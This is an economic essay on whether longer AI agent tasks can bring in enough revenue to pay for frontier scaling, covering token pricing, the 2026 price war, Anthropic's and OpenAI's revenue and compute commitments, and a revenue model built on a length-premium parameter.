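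METR (2026) tested the idea in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a one-percent speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

Six models started from a record set in March and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to adopt, though most were "fiddling with knobs".

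These horizons depend heavily on what a person's work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The last row is roughly each agent's whole speedup priced at the human rate, since both agents had stopped improving well before that budget.

The company selling the model would receive less than half of this money. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the spending went on graphics chips for the agent's experiments, which would leave $330 to $990 of a $3,300 budget for the model. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so the model's share could rise. Even so, on research tasks the seller will probably have to split the revenue with whoever rents out the chips.

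The results are also dated. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and all three now have successors. METR tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might get more out of the same budget.

### Tokens, subscriptions and outcomes

AI companies mostly charge for the tokens a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Rereading text the model has already processed, known as a cache read, costs $0.20 per million tokens.

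Cache reads look like a footnote, but they can dominate the bill for a long task. An agent works in turns, and on each turn it reads the whole history of the job again. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. With the June prices of Fable 5, which Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives as $10, $50 and $1, the bills compare as follows:

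| Length of job | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 turns | $8 | $3.40 |
| 1,000 turns | $530 | $124 |

A job with ten times as many turns cost 67 times as much in June and costs 36 times as much now, because rereading grows with the square of the number of turns. If the number of turns rose in step with human completion time, the cost ratio would climb quickly with length. METR's data show no such climb, probably because agents shorten their history as they go or hand parts of the job to other agents that start afresh. Cheaper cache reads still help long jobs most, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted when Anthropic cut their price by 75% in September.

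A company that charges by the token gets the same price per token for a $60 task as for a $5,000 one. A lawyer or consultant might charge more when a client has more at stake, but the company can't unless the task uses more tokens. The β of its revenue is therefore the rate at which token use rises with task length, whatever the β of the task's value.

AI companies can charge somewhat more for the same tokens on valuable tasks by charging for speed, because buyers in a hurry usually have more to gain. Fable 5.2 can run up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount on some requests that can wait two hours and 40% on those that can wait eight.

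Subscriptions charge a fixed fee for use up to some limit. They suit people who chat with a model, but an agent can use far more tokens than a person chatting. According to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, the infrastructure company Telnyx ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model under a $200-per-employee subscription until Anthropic tightened its rules. Subscription limits now often depend on tokens. OpenAI bases its charges for coding agents on the tokens they use, including those they reread.

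Some companies have tried charging for outcomes. *AI Is changing the price of work* (Hoffman, 2026) describes ProsperAI, whose agents check patients' insurance before medical procedures. Hospitals usually pay for this work by the phone minute, and ProsperAI is moving towards a fee for each successful authorization. Rogo, which sells AI to investment banks, charges per user but is looking into taking a share of the revenue from deals it helps bring about.

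Charging for outcomes moves the risk of failure to the seller. In the 40-hour example, a buyer who pays only for successes should pay up to $3,840 per success, which averages to the same $1,920 per attempt. The seller gains only if it can keep the price near that ceiling, and a rival can undercut an outcome fee as easily as a token price. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as success, which is easy for an insurance authorization but could be hard for a month of open-ended research.

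### The price war

Competition has been pushing token prices down since the summer. Most of these changes are from Woolf's timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Input / output / cache reads, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with cheaper cache reads | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |
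| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 |

A lead in quality doesn't protect a high price for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. It released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days later at a fifth of that price, and Woolf found the two comparable in performance. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 on a par with Fable 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price.

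The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen even faster over a year. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of that of comparable models a year earlier. A task that brought in $100 of revenue last year would bring in about $6 now, so a seller needs either many more tasks or longer ones to earn the same revenue.

OpenAI credits efficiency for the cuts. Its engineers, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced the cost of serving the model by 20% and produced tokens over 15% more efficiently. Together, these gains would lower costs by only about 30%, so they don't fully explain an 80% cut. Competition from China probably explains much of the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI lowered its prices after corporate customers moved tasks to cheaper Chinese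 models. OpenAI's own chart suggests that without the cut, Luna would have been a worse deal than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) says Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 because of the same pressure.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented computers. No company can hold the price of such a model far above the cost of running it, because another company can offer the same model for less. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5 and 87 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

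The price per token exaggerates the cost gap between models, because a weaker model may need more tokens or attempts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizing the Financial Times in *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to Claude Opus 5 in performance and cost per task, even though its tokens were cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna, after its price cut, still cost nearly twice as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which performed about as well.

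Buyers can also divide a long job between models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, priced the job of building a web browser from scratch. It cost a little over $10,000 using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything, and $1,339 when the work was divided between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A frontier company can lose most of the revenue from a long task this way, even if its model is the only one able to do the hardest parts.

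Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Fortune that optimists expect better models to command higher prices, but "that is not how normal technology makes it to market". On Vercel's service for routing requests to AI models, the cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, yet customers were spending more overall. Prices at the top of the market have held up better. Fable's input and output prices didn't change between June and November, and then fell by only 20%. This is consistent with buyers paying extra for a few more points of reliability on long, valuable tasks.

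Spare computing capacity could push prices lower still. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has promised to pay for billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. A company that has to pay for machines whether or not it uses them is better off accepting any price above the small extra cost of running them than leaving them idle. In a slump, a seller might accept $50 for an attempt that uses $144 of computing. In a shortage, buyers would bid against each other and push the price back up towards the ceiling.

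## Whether longer tasks can bring in the revenue that frontier scaling needs

Falling prices are hardest on a company that has already promised to pay for years of computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic signs up for computing long before it knows what its customers will spend, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may not be able to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said it therefore plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

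### How much revenue there is now

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives from the platform. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the platforms kept 30% of the price, Anthropic's revenue would be about 15% lower by OpenAI's method.

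A run rate is also sensitive to one good month. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). By this method, its run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

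Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, and was growing, so a rate of $50 billion at the end of that quarter is more plausible than $70 billion. The higher figure may include money that OpenAI doesn't book as revenue, such as the platforms' share. Using the lower figure, the two companies' combined run rate this autumn was about $130 billion.

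### Anthropic's slower quarter

Anthropic had to publish its accounts this autumn because it was selling shares to the public for the first time. An amendment to its filing on 2 November added the third quarter, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
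| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which attributes the loss partly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes more valuable.

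The slowdown in growth is harder to dismiss. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but without them growth would still have been about 52%, far below 144%.

In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind its rivals' in practical quality, mentions claims that usage dips in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again.

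OpenAI did rebound in the same quarter, with revenue up nearly 50%, or about $3 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If Anthropic had grown by 144% again, it would have taken in $28 billion, $11 billion more than it did. Customers who moved to OpenAI can therefore explain less than a third of the gap. October's jump in the run rate supports Mowshowitz, but Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

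### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports give at least five totals for Anthropic's computing commitments, from $441 billion to $901 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the two lowest and Mowshowitz the middle one. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) has $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) has the highest. They differ because they count different things:

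| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $630 billion | All of those seven contracts |
| About $800 billion | An estimate from the October filing, which left the overall total blank |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November |

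The last figure is the best one for the total, but not all of it is certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of it is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

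The timing of Anthropic's spending commitments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for October 2027 through the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion is spread over 2031 to 2045, at about $30 billion a year. The drop after 2030 probably means only that Anthropic hasn't signed most of its contracts for those years yet.

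In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $117 billion of computing a year would correspond to revenue of about $243 billion, three times October's run rate. Williams also concludes that annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions. Anthropic has, on average, until about the middle of 2029 to reach that level, so growth of roughly 50% a year would be enough.

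That is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth, but it covers only the contracts the company has already signed. If frontier scaling continues, Anthropic will sign more. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment. A company that wants to keep multiplying its computing has to keep multiplying its revenue, unless it borrows the difference.

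### Borrowing against future revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the case that lenders will cover the difference for now. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt for it, mostly for chips. The chip deal works like this:

1. Anthropic promises to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips for five years.
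2. A company created for this one deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors and buys the chips.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Investors charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant fails to pay rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term, because lenders backed Anthropic well before its revenue took off.

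Later events support this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, after investors had seen the slower third quarter. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The total is about $228 billion, or half of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030.

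The argument gets weaker as the sums grow. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion to cover the same proportion. Broadcom and Google also sell the chips that their guarantees help to finance, so if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales just as the guarantees came due.

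OpenAI depends on outside money even more. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company remains far from profitable. Its latest quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections. Lenders and shareholders can fund both companies for several years, but they do so because they expect the revenue to come.

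### The revenue equation

An AI company's revenue from agents is the product of three quantities:

revenue = human-hours of work done by agents × value per human-hour × captured share

Value per human-hour here means replacement cost. Based on the evidence on computing costs, the seller captures around 5% of that for typical agent tasks. At a replacement cost of $60 an hour, the seller gets about $3 per human-hour. The full $130 billion would then correspond to 43 billion human-hours, about what 22 million people work in a year.

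Agents almost certainly don't replace 22 million workers. Some of the revenue comes from people chatting with a model, and some buyers pay more than 5%. Agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have hired a person for.

Because the three quantities multiply, so do their growth rates. If agents do twice as many human-hours at the same value per hour and the captured share falls by half, revenue stays the same. Task length can affect all three, but β describes only its effect on value per human-hour. When tasks get k times as long, value per human-hour changes by a factor of k^(β−1). The time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, so the most that a length premium can do in a year is:

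| β | Change in value per human-hour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 0.79 |
| 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 1.26 |
| 1.2 | × 1.58 |
| 1.3 | × 2.00 |
| 1.48 | × 3.02 |

Tripling revenue through the premium alone requires a β of 1 + log₁₀ 3, or about 1.48, well above the estimates from wages and freelance prices. The wage data are consistent with a β of up to about 1.3 across the whole labour market, and much of that premium is pay for skill. Freelance prices suggest a β of about 0.9, though errors in the recorded hours could have lowered the estimate from a true value of 1.

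Even the table overstates the effect, because it assumes that all the work agents do moves to tasks ten times as long. When the horizon grows from 27 hours to 270, agents can still do the short tasks, and customers will still want them done. In the log-normal example, where the median task takes four hours, the longer horizon would raise the average value per hour by only 13% at β = 1.1 and 28% at β = 1.2 if agents did all the work within their reach. At β = 0.9, the average would fall by 10%.

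A longer horizon also lets agents do tasks that make up more of all working hours, and this effect is larger. In the same example, the share of working hours in tasks short enough for the agents rises from 41% to 90%, a factor of 2.2. With β = 1.1, the two effects together multiply revenue by 2.5, if the agents do every task they can and the captured share doesn't change.

A second tenfold increase, to 2,700 hours, would add only about 10% more hours, because hardly any work would be left out of reach. The first tenfold increase also adds less if long tasks come up less often than short ones. If tasks of every length on the list take up the same total time each year, it adds only about 11% to the hours within reach. Longer horizons can therefore support perhaps a year or two of rapid growth. After that, companies need customers to hand over more of the work that agents can already do.

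### Three scenarios

To see how much β matters, suppose agents do five times as many human-hours next year and price competition cuts the captured share by 40%. At β = 1, revenue triples. The scenarios below start from $130 billion and give the length premium its full effect:

| Scenario | β | Revenue growth | Run rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks pay less per hour, as the freelance prices suggest | 0.9 | 2.4 times | $310 billion |
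| Pay is proportional to time, as for people doing the same kind of work | 1 | 3 times | $390 billion |
| Agents move up to more skilled work, as from bookkeeping to audits | 1.2 | 4.8 times | $620 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of two, but slower adoption could cancel that difference. If human-hours grew 2.5 times rather than five times, the scenario with β = 1.2 would also end at about $310 billion.

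The captured share could change revenue even more. OpenAI's cheapest recent model costs about 6% as much per task as comparable models did a year earlier. If the captured share fell by the same proportion on all work, five times as many hours would bring in 70% less revenue. Companies avoid this drop by selling new models for work that older ones couldn't do, such as longer tasks, until a rival catches up.

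The low scenario would probably be enough for the contracts Anthropic has already signed, because Anthropic needs revenue growth of only about 50% a year, and two years of the low scenario would multiply revenue almost sixfold. To pay for computing that keeps growing several-fold each year, companies would need growth closer to the middle or top row for several consecutive years.

A wage-based forecast also has a ceiling. Corrected for hours, the hackathon team's estimate for the work within reach in the five occupation groups best suited to remote work is $1.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion. If sellers captured 5% of that, they would earn $60 billion to $185 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic already take in an amount within that range, though the estimate uses an American list of occupations and they sell worldwide. At 40%, the highest share in the worked example of a 40-hour task, sellers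 would earn $480 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Whether long tasks can pay for frontier scaling therefore depends more on the share that sellers can keep than on β.

### Two rising curves

Revenue and time horizons have both grown exponentially, which tempts people to conclude that one drives the other. METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 implies that horizons grew about 6.9-fold a year. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months implies tenfold. Set against the run rates that You and Bye give, growth looks like this:

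| Period | Combined run rate, growth per year | Time horizon, growth per year | Ratio of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 times | 6.9 times | 0.59 |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 6.9 times | 0.80 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5 times | 10 times | 0.87 |

The last column shows how many times revenue doubled for each doubling of the horizon. This ratio is a little below 1 and rising, but that doesn't show that β is too. β relates the value of a single task to its length, while total revenue also depends on how many tasks customers buy and what share of their value the seller keeps. Revenue's 4.7-fold growth in 2025 is equally consistent with a β of 0.9, if human-hours grew tenfold and the seller's share fell by 43%, and with a β of 1.2, if human-hours grew 3.2-fold and the seller's share didn't change.

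Three data points are too few to separate these explanations. Almost anything that grew exponentially between 2024 and 2026 would track revenue about as well as the horizon does.

A better test is whether revenue growth speeds up or slows down when horizon growth does, and recently it hasn't. You and Bye suspected in August that revenue growth was slowing within 2026. Since then the combined run rate has risen from $105 billion to about $130 billion in three or four months, a pace that would slightly more than double it in a year. METR's latest estimate, from November, still has horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Revenue might respond to better models only after a delay, in which case its growth could speed up again in 2027. But if the horizon directly set the pace of revenue growth, that pace wouldn't have fallen by more than two-thirds while the horizon kept growing.

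The AI companies could settle the question with their own logs, which record how many tokens customers use on short and long tasks with the same model in the same month. Because 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from usage fees, comparing customers' spending per human-hour across task lengths would come close to measuring β for revenue.

### Progress or diffusion

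You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because models improve (progress) or because more people adopt existing ones (diffusion). Diffusion slows after a few years, when most people who want a product have it, while progress can keep adding revenue for as long as models improve.

You and Bye use ChatGPT as their example of diffusion. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the growth in 2026 may have come from the adoption that followed. If so, revenue growth will keep slowing until agents cross another threshold. You and Bye suggest that the next one could be large projects or office work beyond coding.

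If β is constant, steady growth in the horizon produces steady growth in revenue. But if customers won't hand over a project until an agent can do all of it, revenue might barely move while the horizon goes from 27 hours to 100, and then jump.

Anthropic's customer figures fit both explanations. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year before. If the two figures cover the same customers, nearly three-quarters of today's revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year ago, and new customers then would not account for most of the growth. The growth could still come from diffusion, because a company that gives Claude to 1,000 programmers instead of 100 is adopting an existing tool more widely.

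Anthropic's customer base is also a risk. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Between 5% and 7% of this year's revenue came from customers that Anthropic later found breaking its rules.

You and Bye mention a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. Inferring progress from revenue in this way requires a good estimate of the share of economic value that AI companies capture. A price war can hold revenue down while agents improve a lot, and wider adoption of an unchanged model can raise it.

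Long-range forecasts mostly show that the current growth has to end. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They offer this as a way to think about the growth rate and don't consider it a reasonable forecast.

### Does more computing bring in more revenue?

The case for frontier scaling depends on the idea that spending on computing leads to revenue. Ord, who questioned the costs of agents, also doubts that growth in computing causes the growth in revenue. The two could instead rise together because companies buy more computing when they expect customers and can afford more after customers have paid.

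Tully's figures for Anthropic support some of this doubt. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and two quarters later it took in $2.08. Revenue per dollar of computing therefore roughly tripled, which must be due to better products or to customers discovering existing ones.

This doesn't show that computing is unimportant. Anthropic may have trained the models that sold well in the spring on computing it paid for in 2025, when the ratio was low, so the revenue would have come later than the spending. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which a company does when it needs computing sooner than its long-term contracts can supply it. In that case, customer demand seems to have come before the computing.

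Anthropic's $900.9 billion in computing commitments will help to pay for themselves if more computing causes more revenue, but if demand has to come first, they depend on customers Anthropic doesn't have yet. Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use.

### Work that nobody would pay a person to do

The forecasts above multiply human wages by the hours people work now, so they leave out work that agents could do but that isn't worth paying a person to do. Suppose a company would like to rewrite an old internal tool. The job would take a programmer 400 hours and cost $24,000, but the new tool would be worth only $8,000 to the company, so nobody does it. If an agent could do the job for $1,200, or 5% of the programmer's cost, the company would pay for it.

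There may be a lot of work that customers would pay AI to do but would not hire a person for, particularly among long tasks, because a long job has to be worth a lot before anyone hires a person. This work could push revenue past the ceiling that the wage estimates imply. It would also explain how today's revenue can correspond to 22 million workers' hours without 22 million people losing their jobs.

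But such work pays less. The tool is worth $20 per human-hour to its buyer, a third of the programmer's wage, so the seller cannot capture more than a third of the replacement cost. Somebody judged the long tasks that people do today to be worth hundreds of hours of wages, which is a much stricter test than the one for tasks that only agents do. Estimates of β from human prices may therefore be too high for the long tasks that agents take on.

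Lower prices raise revenue only if customers buy enough more to outweigh the price cut. Spending on Vercel's service rose this year even though its cost per token fell by more than half, so token use must have grown more than 2.3-fold. This is encouraging for sellers, although some of the growth would have happened without price cuts.

### Agents that speed up AI research

An AI company can also use its own agents. This brings in no revenue, but it could lower the cost of frontier scaling. The benefit of a task done this way can far exceed its replacement cost, for example when an agent speeds up the training of a large model by one percent.

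Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. In its amendment of 2 November, it wrote that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

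If agents halved the computing required to train a model of a given ability, a $10 billion model would cost $5 billion, and its developer would need half the revenue to pay for it. The ability to do long tasks matters a lot for such savings, because research consists largely of long, open-ended projects. So the benefit of long tasks to AI companies could rise faster than their length, even if ordinary customers pay the same hourly rate at every length.

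The savings may not stay with the company, though. Rivals will use agents in the same way, and the competition that has cut token prices would pass much of the benefit on to customers. Companies that can train a given model for half the money may also continue frontier scaling by spending the full $10 billion on a better one. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing, which makes better AI. Faster research strengthens the last step, but the loop still needs customers whose spending grows as fast as the computing bill.

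### More code, but not as much more software

Agents have advanced furthest in software, so it gives the earliest evidence of whether more agent work means more value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

At the upper figure, programmers produced 2.8 times as much code activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so releases per unit of activity fell by more than half. A forecaster who multiplied the hours that agents worked by a programmer's wage would overstate the value to customers by a factor of about two, or more if the extra releases attracted fewer users.

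AI companies get paid for tokens whether or not customers benefit from them, so their revenue can grow faster than the benefit for a while. Customers may accept this while they experiment, but a finance director who sees the token bill triple while the number of products rises by 30% will eventually ask for a smaller bill. Anthropic's customers were still spending much more in September than a year earlier, so most of them hadn't reached that point.

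One possible explanation for the result is that writing code is only part of the work of a release. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 30 go into writing code and 70 into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If an agent writes the code instantly, the same team can produce at most 43% more releases, however much code the agent writes, because each release still takes the other 70 hours.

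Agents with longer horizons might remove that limit by also doing the testing and much of the reviewing. In the example, each extra hour the agent takes over is worth more than the one before. Automating 30 hours multiplies the team's output by 1.4, automating 60 multiplies it by 2.5, and automating 90 multiplies it by 10. Customers would then have reason to pay more per hour for an agent that does the whole project than for one that only writes the code, and β for the buyer's benefit would be well above 1.

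This premium depends on people handing over the remaining hours of work too. If a release takes 100 hours of human work, and a manager must still spend ten of them understanding and approving it, output per human hour can't rise more than tenfold, even with an agent that could work alone for a year.
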